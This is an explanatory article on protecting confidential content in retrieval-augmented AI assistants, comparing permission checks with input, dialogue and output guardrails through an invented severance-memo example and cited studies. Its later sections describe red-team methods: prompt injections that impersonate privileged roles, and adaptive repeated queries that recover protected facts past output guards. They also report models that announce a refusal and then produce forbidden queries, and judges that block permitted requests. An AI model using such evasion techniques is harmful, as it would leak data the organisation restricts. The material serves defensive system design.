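# Access control and conversational guardrails in retrieval-augmented language model systems

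## How a retrieval-augmented system answers, and where it can be controlled

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions from a chosen collection of documents. Software searches the collection for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, a program trained to produce text, which uses them to write an answer. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a research team at Facebook in 2020 and attributes its spread to its low cost and up-to-date answers compared with retraining a model on new material.

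Companies use RAG to let staff ask questions about the company's own files. Few companies let everyone read everything, so the assistant needs a way to withhold some content from some people, either through access control or through guardrails. Access control enforces authorisation decisions in software that the language model cannot override. Guardrails are checks or instructions that deal with the content of the conversation, such as screening the question, inspecting the answer or instructing the model to decline certain requests.

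The example throughout is an invented company whose assistant searches 100,000 indexed passages. One of its engineers is allowed to read 2,000 of them, or 2%: design notes, test reports and the staff handbook. After hearing rumours of a restructuring, the engineer asks the assistant what severance terms people will get. The answer is in a memo that only a few executives and personnel staff may read. The engineer is asking a natural question, not attacking the system, but the assistant's search is good at finding the passage that answers it.

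### From sign-in to answer

Before anyone asks a question, indexing software splits each document into passages called chunks and indexes them separately. Chunk size is a compromise, because long chunks blur several ideas together and very short ones split a single idea. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A vector database stores the embeddings with the text and any labels, such as the department that owns the document.

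When the engineer signs in, an identity service confirms who they are. The embedding model converts the question into a list of numbers too, and the database compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity, which for a question q and a chunk c is

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The database returns the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k, often after a second model has reordered a longer initial list. If k is 10, the database returns ten chunks for the engineer's question, and the memo's severance paragraphs will probably be near the top.

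The software then combines its standing instructions, the ten chunks and the question into a single text, the prompt. The model writes its answer from the prompt and what it learned in training. The engineer sees only the answer. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026), a technical essay on permissions in RAG, stresses that the application, not the user, selects this added context, and concludes that authorisation should happen at the point of selection.

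*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from source documents to delivered response into six stages, and pairs the places where an attacker can act with places where a defender can. A company system also needs a sign-in step. The table shows where each kind of control can be applied.

| Step | What ordinary software can enforce | What a guardrail can judge |
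|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Copy each document's permissions onto its chunks; leave some documents out | Nothing yet: there is no conversation |
| Sign-in | Establish who is asking | Nothing yet |
| Query | Decide whether this person may use the assistant at all | The wording and topic of the question |
| Embedding and search | Keep forbidden chunks out of the results | Nothing: the search compares numbers |
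| Prompt assembly | Check each chunk, and any saved conversation, against the reader's permissions | Whether retrieved text contains suspicious instructions |
| Generation | Limit the tools and data the model can reach | Whether to decline, under the model's instructions or training |
| Answer | Check permissions again before opening a cited document | Whether the finished text looks confidential |

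Prompt assembly is the last step at which software can keep the memo away from the model. Later controls must work on text that already draws on it. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) assume that the model may leak any context it receives, and they therefore separate one customer's data from another's before the software composes the prompt.

Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues survey, 42 study material planted in the collection before retrieval, and 16 study the extraction of private contents. The engineer's question belongs to neither group because it requires no trick.

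### Who is asking, and what they may read

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that party may read a given item or take a given action. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the two. The distinction matters in the example because the engineer's sign-in is valid but does not entitle them to read the memo.

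The NIST guide also separates the component that makes an access decision from the one that applies it, called the enforcement point. A company can make good decisions but enforce them in too few places. For example, its file server may block the engineer from opening the memo, while the assistant's index, which holds a copy of the same text, has no access check.

The simplest way to record who has access is an access control list (ACL), which names the users and groups that may read or change an item. Hu and colleagues warn that people accumulate privileges when nobody removes old entries. Three models are commonly used to decide who gets access.

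- By role: the company attaches permissions to a job, such as personnel manager, and whoever holds the job inherits them.
- By attribute: a rule compares properties of the reader, the document and the circumstances. Personnel staff might read confidential personnel files, but only from the office network. The rule covers a new employee without anyone editing it.
- By relationship: access follows a link between a person and a thing. The memo's author may read it, and so may the members of the restructuring project.

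OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide for software developers from a non-profit security foundation, recommends using attributes and relationships rather than roles in new applications, because the number of roles grows quickly once a rule depends on several conditions at once. The company's choice of access-control model makes little difference to the search, because each model produces a permit or a deny for one reader and one document.

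### A check that nobody can go around

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the requirements for such a check in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the reader's authority may have changed in between. In a RAG system, the principle applies to every chunk of every search, including chunks still in a conversation from last week, when the engineer may have belonged to a different project.

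The check adds little delay, so speed is a weak reason to skip it. Arceo and Narsing measured the check at about 19 milliseconds, most of which was a round trip to the authentication server, while a model reached over the internet took three to seven seconds to write its answer.

A second principle of Saltzer and Schroeder, fail-safe defaults, applies to the choice between permissions and guardrails. Access should require explicit permission and otherwise be refused. A mistake in such a system tends to lock out somebody who should have access, and that person complains. A system that lists what to refuse tends to fail by allowing access it should have refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use. An instruction to the model not to discuss severance has this weakness, because such instructions cover only the topics somebody thought of.

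*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, deals with computers whose users hold different security clearances. Its central idea is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson judged that one commercial operating system of the day, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too big for that.

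A language model is a poor reference monitor by this standard. It has billions of parameters, nobody can test it completely, and the wording of a prompt can change what it does. A simple keyword filter could be small, tamper-proof and always active, but it would check the words in the answer, while the access rule depends on who is reading them. A permission check at the search step can meet all three requirements if there is no other way to reach the index.

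Anderson's report also describes "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system to show its weaknesses. Their attacks can prove that a system has a flaw but not that it is secure, because a better team might succeed where they failed. For the same reason, withstanding a few hundred hostile questions doesn't prove that a guardrail is secure.

### Why relevance is not permission

Arceo and Narsing write the requirement for secure retrieval as a set with two conditions. For a query q from a user u, over a collection D, the search should return

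{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here θ is a relevance threshold and P is the authorisation policy. In a top-k search, θ is the score of the k-th chunk rather than a fixed value. Ordinary search tests only the first condition. The memo easily meets that condition but fails the second.

Better ranking cannot make retrieval respect access permissions. If a company files the same paragraph in an open folder and a restricted one, the two copies have identical embeddings, so no similarity measure can distinguish them. The system has to get the permissions from a source other than the text.

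In the example, if permission had nothing to do with relevance, ten results would include on average 9.8 chunks that the engineer is not allowed to read. In practice, engineers mostly ask about engineering, so their usual searches will return far fewer restricted chunks, though a question about severance may well return more than that average.

Arceo and Narsing tested retrieval with and without a permission check, using three invented tenants with 100 documents each. A tenant is a customer or department whose data must stay separate from others' on a shared system. In 300 probes, a user from one tenant asked for another's material. The leakage rate, the share of probes whose search results included at least one forbidden chunk, was 98 to 100% without the check and 0% with it.

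The probes targeted forbidden documents, so a leak rate near 100% shows that relevance ranking worked, and everyday questions would leak less often. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, where the tenants' documents were nearly alike, 52% of queries leaked. The zero rate follows from the design whenever the filter works, and the experiment confirms that it worked in this software. The experiment used a simple mock-up of the sign-in service, so it did not test for mistaken identity.

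Another 90 probes contained prompt injections, here meaning attempts in the question itself to override instructions or impersonate a privileged role. With the permission check, none returned forbidden text, because the check never interprets the wording of the question. Without it, 62 to 80% returned forbidden text, and the cause was ordinary relevance ranking.

### The confused deputy

A program in the company's system must be able to read all 100,000 chunks to search them for everybody. A known danger is that a user can get such a program to misuse its permissions. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how Tymshare, a firm that sold shared computer time, lost its billing records this way. A compiler there had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive their debugging output. One user named the billing file, which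 was in the compiler's directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program with broad authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy considered having the compiler refuse the name of the billing file but rejected the idea because the same directory held other sensitive files, and there would be more. A list of topics that an assistant must not discuss has the same problem.

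The search service in the example becomes a confused deputy when it uses its own permission to read everything to answer the engineer. An ACL on the memo does not help if the service makes the request under its own identity. The fix is to search with the engineer's permissions, which cover 2,000 chunks.

The language model is harder to control. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C calls such models "inherently confusable". They enforce no boundary between instructions and data within a prompt, so they can treat an outsider's text as an instruction. David C doubts this can ever be fully fixed and advises designers to use deterministic controls outside the model to limit what the system can do.

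### Withholding the memo or asking for silence

If the search covers only the 2,000 chunks the engineer is allowed to read, it finds the handbook's page on notice periods, and the assistant answers from that page. The memo cannot enter the prompt, no matter how the engineer rephrases the question.

Now suppose the search covers everything, and the prompt contains both the memo and an instruction to keep confidential matters secret. The model may follow the instruction once, but it has to do so again for every paraphrase, request for a summary and follow-up question. Even a refusal to discuss "the severance terms in the restructuring plan" would confirm to the engineer that a plan exists. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder called controlling information after its release "putting strings on information", and found that few systems tried it and that their mechanisms were incomplete.

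Withholding the memo depends on certain conditions. Arceo and Narsing assume that sign-in assigns each request to the right tenant, that ownership labels stay fixed after indexing, and that the database applies the filter faithfully. They exclude what the model learned in training and side channels, which are observable effects, such as response time, that reveal something about hidden data. A filter also cannot detect that a label is wrong. If a manager saves a copy of the memo in an open folder, the search will deliver it to the engineer with every check passed, and an output filter that recognises severance figures might be the only remaining safeguard. Comparing permissions with guardrails therefore requires identifying which failures each control prevents and under what assumptions.

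## What input filters, dialogue rails and output filters do

A guardrail can check only the text it receives. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from NVIDIA, offers most of the common kinds of guardrail, which NVIDIA calls rails. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists rails for the question (input rails), the retrieved text, the course of the conversation, calls to outside tools and the answer (output rails). Input and output rails are the most common.

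| Guardrail | What it receives | What it can do | What it has no information about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | A question, chunk or answer | Block the text or mask the match | What the text means |
| Classifier model | The question, or the question and answer | Block, usually with a fixed refusal | Who is asking |
| Dialogue rail | The question and the conversation so far | Give a scripted reply, start an action or let the model answer | Whether this person may have the answer |
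| Check on retrieved text | The chunks from the search | Drop or mask them | Who may read each chunk |
| Output filter | The answer, sometimes with the question | Block or edit | Who may learn the facts in it |

### Rules and classifiers

The simplest filter looks for a pattern of characters, such as nine digits in a row or the form of an email address. It runs quickly, is easy to test and gives the same result every time. It would catch an employee's identity number in an answer but not the severance terms, because "three weeks' pay for each year of service" has no distinctive form. A rule against the word "severance" would catch some answers about the memo, but it would also catch harmless questions about the staff handbook.

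A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as safe and unsafe. An operator can use a model built for this purpose or ask a general language model to classify the text. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* describes both approaches. In the self-check for user messages, NVIDIA's library inserts the message into a prompt that describes what to block and asks the model whether to block it. If the model answers yes, the user gets a fixed refusal.

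The longer of NVIDIA's two sample prompts tells the model to block abusive language, requests for "sensitive or personal information" and anything containing code. A company that used it unchanged would block many of its own engineers' questions. NVIDIA presents the samples as starting points only.

The library also connects to ready-made safety models, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. The sample policy for ShieldGemma covers hate speech, dangerous content, sexually explicit material and harassment, and the engineer's severance question falls under none of these.

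Checking the question first adds a delay. According to NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ*, the library can hide this delay by running the check while the main model generates its answer, then discarding the answer if the check fails.

Many classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold catches more forbidden text but also blocks more harmless text. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, compared 18 guardrail models and found very different trade-offs between missing forbidden text and blocking harmless text. Some models blocked large amounts of safe content.

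Harmless requests on a sensitive topic are especially hard to classify. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors that use a language model's internal activity to recognise harmful requests, pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. The main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests when they used thresholds carried over from other data. Other classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many harmful ones. A company would face a similar difficulty with severance, because questions about the handbook use much the same words as questions about the memo.

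### Scripted dialogue

A dialogue rail steers the conversation along paths a developer wrote in advance. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes three stages.

1. Recognise the intent. The developer supplies example messages, each with a label for what the user wants. The library finds the five examples most similar to the new message, puts them in a prompt and asks a model to label the message.
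2. Choose the next step. If a script covers that intent, the script decides. If none does, the library gives the model the five most relevant scripts and asks it to predict what should come next.
3. Produce the reply. The library uses a prewritten message if there is one. Otherwise the model writes the reply, with retrieved chunks in its prompt if the assistant has a document collection.

In NVIDIA's worked example, a user asks how many people were unemployed in March. The model labels this as a question about headline numbers, the library retrieves passages from a jobs report, and the model uses them to write an answer.

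The invented company could write a script that answers every question about severance with "Please contact the personnel department." The reply would be predictable once the library had recognised the intent, but recognition depends on a model's prediction. NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* warns that the library sometimes generalises wrongly from its examples, so a rail can miss messages it should catch and trigger on others it shouldn't. For example, if the engineer asked what would happen to their pay if the team closed, the model might label the question as one about salaries rather than severance. Even when the script works, it gives everyone the same reply, including the personnel manager who wrote the memo.

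Dialogue rails are better suited to guiding a conversation than to protecting confidential information. For example, a script can have the assistant ask for an order number before it discusses a refund, and an occasional failure to ask does little damage.

### Checks on retrieved text

A retrieval rail acts after the search and before the model receives the prompt. It can reject or alter a chunk, so in principle it could keep the memo from the model. To do so reliably, it would need information about which reader the chunk is for, but the standard checks use only the text.

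One such check, described in NVIDIA's *PII Detection*, masks personal information. A developer lists the kinds of detail to look for, such as names, phone numbers and card numbers, and a detector gives each likely match a confidence score. The library then blocks the text or replaces each match with a placeholder, and it can do the same to questions and answers. Applied to the memo, the check might remove the executives' names but leave the severance terms, because a number of weeks' pay doesn't identify anyone.

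A company could instead mask personal information in the documents before indexing them. However, *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, points out that masking may have to wait until after retrieval if the system needs that information to find the right chunks. For example, the system may need a customer's name to find their complaint.

Only one of the library's two guardrail engines can run retrieval rails. The library uses that engine by default when a configuration includes retrieval rails, and raises an error if the developer has explicitly selected the other. This is better than silently skipping the check. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes another approach, in which an application sends retrieved text to a separate checking service that returns a verdict without generating an answer.

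The library's fact-checking rail also uses the retrieved chunks. It has a model check whether the chunks support the finished answer. In NVIDIA's example, a score below 0.5 leads to a refusal. The check helps stop the assistant from inventing things, but it doesn't protect confidentiality, because an accurate account of the severance terms passes if the memo is among the chunks.

### Checking and redacting the answer

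An output filter checks the finished answer and can block it or mask parts of it. NVIDIA's longer sample prompt for this check also includes the user's question, and requires the answer to be polite, non-controversial and free of sensitive or personal information.

An output filter works only if it acts before the user reads the answer. Assistants often display text as the model generates it, and NVIDIA's library lets the developer choose whether to check each portion before or after showing it to the user. Showing it first is faster, but the engineer could read the severance figure before the filter blocks the rest.

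The developer must also decide what happens when the checking service is unavailable. Some of NVIDIA's integrations let the message through, and others stop it. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a filter that protects confidential text should stop the message.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, tested an output filter that used pattern rules to look for email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers. They created 100 English documents, including emails, medical notes and support tickets, and put one invented personal detail in each. The simulated attacker knew something that identified the document, such as a project name, and asked for the personal detail in three wordings and five languages.

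None of the 60 details with fixed formats leaked in any language. The other 40 were names and street addresses, which have no fixed format. In English, 35 of those 40 (87.5%) leaked through at least one of the three wordings.

The researchers then added an input filter, a language model that blocked or allowed each question. With it, no names or addresses leaked in English, Chinese or German, but 3 of 40 (7.5%) still leaked in Arabic and 7 of 40 (17.5%) in Swahili. The same small model translated the questions, screened them and wrote the answers, so poor translation may explain part of the difference between languages. A different model used as the filter blocked 1,498 of 1,500 questions.

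Every question in the test was an attack, so a filter that blocked everything would have achieved an even better result than that second figure. Li and colleagues did not measure how often either model would block harmless questions.

They also examined 17 cases that had passed a version of the input filter. When they attached the source document to each question, the filter blocked 15 of the 17. It had apparently missed these earlier because it lacked information about what the question would retrieve. However, they supplied the correct document by hand and again tested no harmless questions.

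### The asker's permissions are not in the text

If the engineer and the personnel manager type the same question about severance, a content filter receives the same words from both and has no basis for treating them differently. If it blocks 95% of such questions from engineers, it will also block 95% of them from personnel staff. Training a better classifier does not help because the words are still identical, just as better ranking could not separate two identical paragraphs in folders with different permissions.

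The application has to supply the missing information. NVIDIA's library allows an application to choose different guardrails for different signed-in users, so the company could apply the severance script to engineers and not to personnel staff. The application must choose the policy and enforce identity itself. NVIDIA's security guidelines also require any database access to use the permissions of the person asking. In *CONTROLNET*, a proposal for a RAG firewall, Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025) likewise judge that guardrails often fall short in systems where users have different roles.

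The application could also put the engineer's permissions in a prompt and ask a model to apply them, but the outcome would again depend on the model's judgement.

### Rare questions and false alarms

Even a filter that could recognise most forbidden questions may block many more harmless ones, because forbidden questions are rare. Suppose the company's staff ask 10,000 questions a day, and 10 of them seek something the asker may not read. If a filter detects 95% of the forbidden questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, then on an average day it catches 9.5 forbidden questions and blocks about 100 harmless ones.

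The share of blocked questions that are really forbidden is called precision. If p is the share of all questions that are forbidden, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

With p = 0.001, d = 0.95 and f = 0.01, precision is 8.7%. About 11 of every 12 questions the filter blocks are permitted ones, and it still misses a forbidden question every other day.

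Better detection hardly changes this, since even a filter that caught all 10 forbidden questions would have a precision of 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 49%, because nearly all the questions are harmless. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar calculation for defences against impersonation and recommends checking only the interactions where a mistake would do serious harm. Attacks make up a larger share of those interactions, so more of the alarms are correct. The company could run its filter only when a search returns personnel files, if it has labelled those files correctly.

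Tests of real detectors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studied detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had a 0.879 chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless case, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every attack it caught. It flagged about 12% of ordinary activity and 39% of the harmless cases chosen to be difficult. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless cases used to measure it.

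*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-alarm rates for four defences on one set of harmless prompts: 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for the paper's own system and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. At those rates, the defences would wrongly block between 10 and 220 questions a day at the company's volume. The paper is about attempts to make a model break its safety rules, so its figures are only a rough guide to a filter for confidential topics. A filter can also achieve a low false-alarm rate simply by blocking very little.

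Many evaluations leave out false alarms. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared six published defences for systems that connect models to outside tools and found a usable figure for the false-alarm rate for only three.

NVIDIA warns that overblocking is more likely when several guardrails run together. If three filters each block 1% of harmless questions, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block about 3%.

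### Repeated attempts

A small miss rate also grows with repetition. If a filter misses 1% of forbidden questions, and someone makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Independence means that the result of one attempt does not affect the next. Real attempts are related, so the true figure can be higher or lower than 63%. If a filter always responds to a message the same way, sending that message 100 times gives the same result 100 times, and the chance of success stays at 1%. A person who reads each reply before asking again can do much better than 63%, because even a partial answer may suggest what to ask next. In general, filters do worse against attackers who adapt than against a fixed list of test questions.

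### Copied words and recovered facts

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of what a persistent questioner can learn. The collection held 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, with rules about which ones a reader could open or quote. For each document, people wrote three factual questions, which the researchers hid from the system and used only for scoring. The search returned the top three documents. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the researchers used three other small models for comparison.

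The study tested four defences: a permission filter before generation, a minimum similarity score for retrieved documents, an instruction to summarise in the model's own words, and an output guard. The guard standardised the text so that trivial changes would not hide a match, then removed any run of eight words that matched a protected document. An automated attacker had three queries per document and could use each reply, refusal or redaction to choose its next query.

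The results below are for Qwen3-8B on 40 documents that the search found but the reader was not allowed to quote. Copying means reproducing at least 20 consecutive tokens (words or word fragments).

| Defence | Documents with visible copying | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Output guard | 0% | 48.3% |
| Summary instruction and output guard | 0% | 39.2% |
| Permission filter and output guard | 0% | 22.5% |
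| All three | 0% | 27.5% |

The output guard stopped the copying as designed, but the attacker still recovered 48.3% of the facts, compared with 60.0% without the guard. With only 40 documents, the margins of error for these figures overlap, so the guard may have had little effect on how many facts the attacker recovered.

With the guard in place, the attacker recovered 3.3% of the facts after one query, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. If each query had independently recovered 3.3%, the total after three would have been less than 10%. A test with only one query would therefore have overstated how well the guard protects against repeated queries.

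The 22.5% in the permission filter's row reflects documents that the rules allowed the model to answer from but the reader could not quote. The filter rightly let these through. In a related test with correct labels, the filter removed every document that was closed to the reader. When the software treated missing labels as permission, 12.5% of the closed documents got through. Treating missing labels as a refusal stopped them all but made answers to ordinary questions slightly worse.

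The guard fails to protect facts because it only compares wording. Suppose the memo reads, "Departing staff will receive three weeks' salary for every completed year of service," and the assistant tells the engineer, "It's three weeks per year worked." The answer shares only two consecutive words with the memo, so a guard looking for runs of eight removes nothing, yet the engineer now knows the terms. Shortening the run to two words would catch this answer, but also many harmless ones. If the engineer asks whether there will be redundancies, the answer "yes" reveals the plan without using any of the memo's wording.

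Other results make the size of the leak less certain. With the guard in place, the attacker recovered 62.7% of the facts from Wikipedia documents but 24.4% from scientific papers. Qwen3-8B may have known some of the Wikipedia facts from its training, in which case they did not leak from the collection. However, the automated scoring may have understated the leak, because it checked for exact answers and detected only about half the cases in which human raters found that a response revealed some of the source's content.

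The raters also found that the guard's effect varied by model. In a sample of 18 responses for each model and defence, the guard reduced the share revealing substantial content from 67% to 39% for Microsoft's Phi-4-14B and from 33% to zero for Qwen3-8B. An output guard can therefore reduce disclosure in some settings, although the zero comes from only 18 responses.

A model could have learned the contents of the test documents in training, but not those of the company's memo, so any severance terms in the answer would have come from the search.

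### How far to trust published results

Liu and colleagues also reviewed 118 studies of defences for RAG systems, and in 108 the researchers reported that their defence improved protection. Most had tested it under easy conditions. The attacker was allowed a single query in 51 studies and none in 25, and could ask several and adapt to the replies in only 11. Most also used general question-answering collections, which contain little sensitive material to leak.

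Only 21 of the 118 studies measured disclosure as their main result, meaning whether protected content reached the user or could be reconstructed. Of the 14 of these that examined the answers themselves, about five recorded an adaptive attacker recovering protected material. Sixteen of all the studies looked at authorised users, although they are most of the people a company's assistant serves.

Defences that suppress more text also tend to make answers worse. One method in the review discarded retrieved passages whose similarity to the question fell outside a chosen range. This reduced copying but lowered a standard answer-quality score from 0.39 to 0.13. A company comparing filters needs measures of both copying and answer quality from the same test, along with the number of attempts the attacker had.

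### Where guardrails do well

Guardrails can check what a user asks the assistant to do, which an ACL does not describe. An ACL records that the engineer may read a test report, but it has no entry for asking the assistant to turn the report into an insulting message about a colleague, or for asking a customer-service assistant for its views on an election. NVIDIA's library includes ready-made controls for harmful content and for keeping a conversation on topic, which file permissions cannot provide.

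Guardrails suit these tasks because a classifier can work from the text alone. It does not need to know the reader's department to judge whether a message is abusive. Mistakes are also usually easier to repair. The company can apologise for a rude answer, but an apology would not undo showing the engineer the severance terms.

Redaction is useful within documents that people are allowed to read. An engineer may need a test report that contains a customer's phone number. A permission check on the whole report either grants access to the number or withholds the test results. A pattern rule can remove the number and leave the rest.

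## Asking the model to apply the permissions

A content filter can't distinguish the engineer from the personnel manager, because both type the same words. An obvious remedy is to tell a model who is asking and what that person may read, and let it decide whether to answer. This assumes that the company's software has correctly identified the person and passed that identity to the model.

Asking the model to apply the permissions has some appeal. Somebody has to maintain the permissions on 100,000 chunks, whereas a rule such as "only executives and personnel staff may learn about the restructuring" takes a minute to write. A model might also apply that rule to a document nobody has labelled.

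Developers have tried four ways to have a model enforce permissions: writing the rules into its prompt, having a second model judge the request or the answer, training a model on examples of who may ask what, and altering the model's internal calculations as it writes. All four are guardrails, because the outcome depends on how a model applies the rule. Unless a judge stops the question first, the search can still give the model documents the user isn't allowed to see, and the model then has to withhold them.

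### Rules in the prompt

Much of the evidence comes from databases. In a text-to-SQL system, a language model turns a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Such systems are good for testing permissions because software can list every table and column that a query uses. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, define the correct decision for a role r as

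allow if Perm(Y) ⊆ Π(r), otherwise deny

Here Y is the correct query for the question, Perm(Y) is the set of columns and operations Y needs, and Π(r) is the set that role r permits. Every test question therefore has a definite right answer.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) added permissions to Spider and BIRD, two public collections of database questions. It gave each database four roles, ranging from one that could read everything to one that could read only a few harmless tables. This produced about 55,000 test questions. The model received the permissions with each question and had to either write the query or refuse.

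They scored the refusals with a measure called F1, which combines precision (P), here the share of refusals that were correct, with recall (R), the share of forbidden requests that the model refused. A perfect score is 1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Without worked examples in its prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 on Spider and 0.70 on BIRD. Its recall on Spider was 71%, so it failed to refuse 29% of the forbidden requests. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.60 and 0.55. It sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query.

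Longer policies reduced recall. With a few worked examples to follow, GPT-4o-mini had a recall on BIRD of 92% with the shortest policies, which averaged 2,700 characters, and 69% with the longest, which averaged 22,700. A bare list of the 2,000 chunks that the engineer may read would be longer still, at a dozen characters each. Rules written by folder or department would be shorter, but the model would then have to work out which rule covers each chunk.

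Combinations of rules are difficult too. OrgAccess, a 2025 test set of invented workplace permissions, has three levels of difficulty, with one, three or five permissions applying at once. The model must decide whether to grant full access, grant partial access or refuse. When Klisura and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on it, the average F1 across the three outcomes was 0.29 at the easiest level, 0.23 at the middle one and 0.20 at the hardest. At the two harder levels, the model never correctly granted full access, so its F1 for that outcome was zero. They also report that GPT-4.1, a stronger model, struggled with interacting rules in the original OrgAccess tests.

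Newer models have overtaken all of these, but the problem persisted into 2026. Fei and Yang tested recent text-to-SQL systems on 21,502 questions across 53 databases and found that putting the policy in the prompt did not reliably prevent forbidden queries. They describe a "refusal cliff", in which a model applies the rule correctly in its written reasoning and then produces a query that breaks it.

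### A second model as judge

Klisura and colleagues also split the work between two models. The first wrote the query without regard to permissions, and the second checked the query against the policy and allowed or denied it. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.88 on Spider and from 0.70 to 0.85 on BIRD. The second model has an easier task than a single model doing both jobs, because a finished query specifies the exact columns it will read.

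Precision fell from 89% to 53% when Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, judged the same kind of queries on Spider instead. Nearly half of its refusals therefore blocked something the person was entitled to see.

Long policies had a similar effect on the GPT-4o-mini judge. From the shortest to the longest policies on BIRD, its recall stayed at 94% or above, but its precision fell from 86% to 53%. The paper also reports that the leakage rate, which it defines as the rate of queries wrongly allowed, rose from 5.5% to 33%. That is hard to reconcile with the judge's 97% recall on the longest policies, which means it allowed only about 3% of forbidden requests. The 33% is probably the share of permitted requests that the judge refused.

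In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built model judges into a RAG system using NVIDIA's guardrail library. An input filter receives the question, the user's role and a plain-language description of each role. It works out which roles the question might reasonably come from and checks whether the user has one of them. A fact-checker later compares the answer with the retrieved text, and an output filter judges whether the answer suits the user's role.

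The test material came from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which a character's class determines which spells it can use. The collection held 603 spell descriptions, and each class could read only about its own spells. The correct response was to block 261 of the 389 test questions and answer the other 128. The comparison system was a static filter that matched the user's class against labels on the documents and passed the permitted documents to the same answering model.

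The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, the best judge of the four models. The last two rows are estimates based on the published precision and recall.

| Result | ARBITER | Static filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 91% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Forbidden questions answered, of 261 | About 23 | About 5 |
| Permitted questions blocked or unanswered, of 128 | About 35 | About 32 |

Forbidden questions that got an answer account for nearly all of the six-percentage-point gap. ARBITER answered more than four times as many of these as the static filter did.

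The static filter's errors came from the search and the answering model, not from its permission check. In some cases the search missed the right document because the document's similarity score was too low. In others the answering model described a forbidden spell from what it had learned in training. The second kind of error would not affect the restructuring memo, which is not in any model's training data.

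The choice of game probably helped ARBITER, because a language model's training data covers which spells belong to a wizard and which to a cleric, but not who is working on the company's restructuring.

ARBITER's advantage is that an administrator can change a role by editing its description. Lorenzo and colleagues accept that the gap in accuracy may be too large for classified documents or tightly regulated finance. They did not measure the delay from running several model checks on each question.

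### Training a model on roles

A developer can also fine-tune a model, or train it further, to apply permissions. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained this way for two invented organisations with 20 roles each. Each training example paired a role with a request and showed whether to grant it. Some models learned only to grant or deny access, while others learned to write the answer or a refusal.

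The best accuracy was 90.0% on one type of data and 89.3% on the other, both from models that only decided whether to grant a request. However, they wrongly granted 18.9% and 25.2% of unauthorised requests, respectively. Their overall accuracy looks better because they rarely refused permitted requests.

Most of the models rejected nearly every request from a role that did not exist in the organisation. They did worse when a real employee asked for something meant for a different role. The best models refused 82% of those requests on one type of data and 75% on the other. Some requests carried deliberately corrupted role labels, such as "01.02" for "1.2", and even the best model rejected only 67% of these, whereas ordinary software can reject every malformed label.

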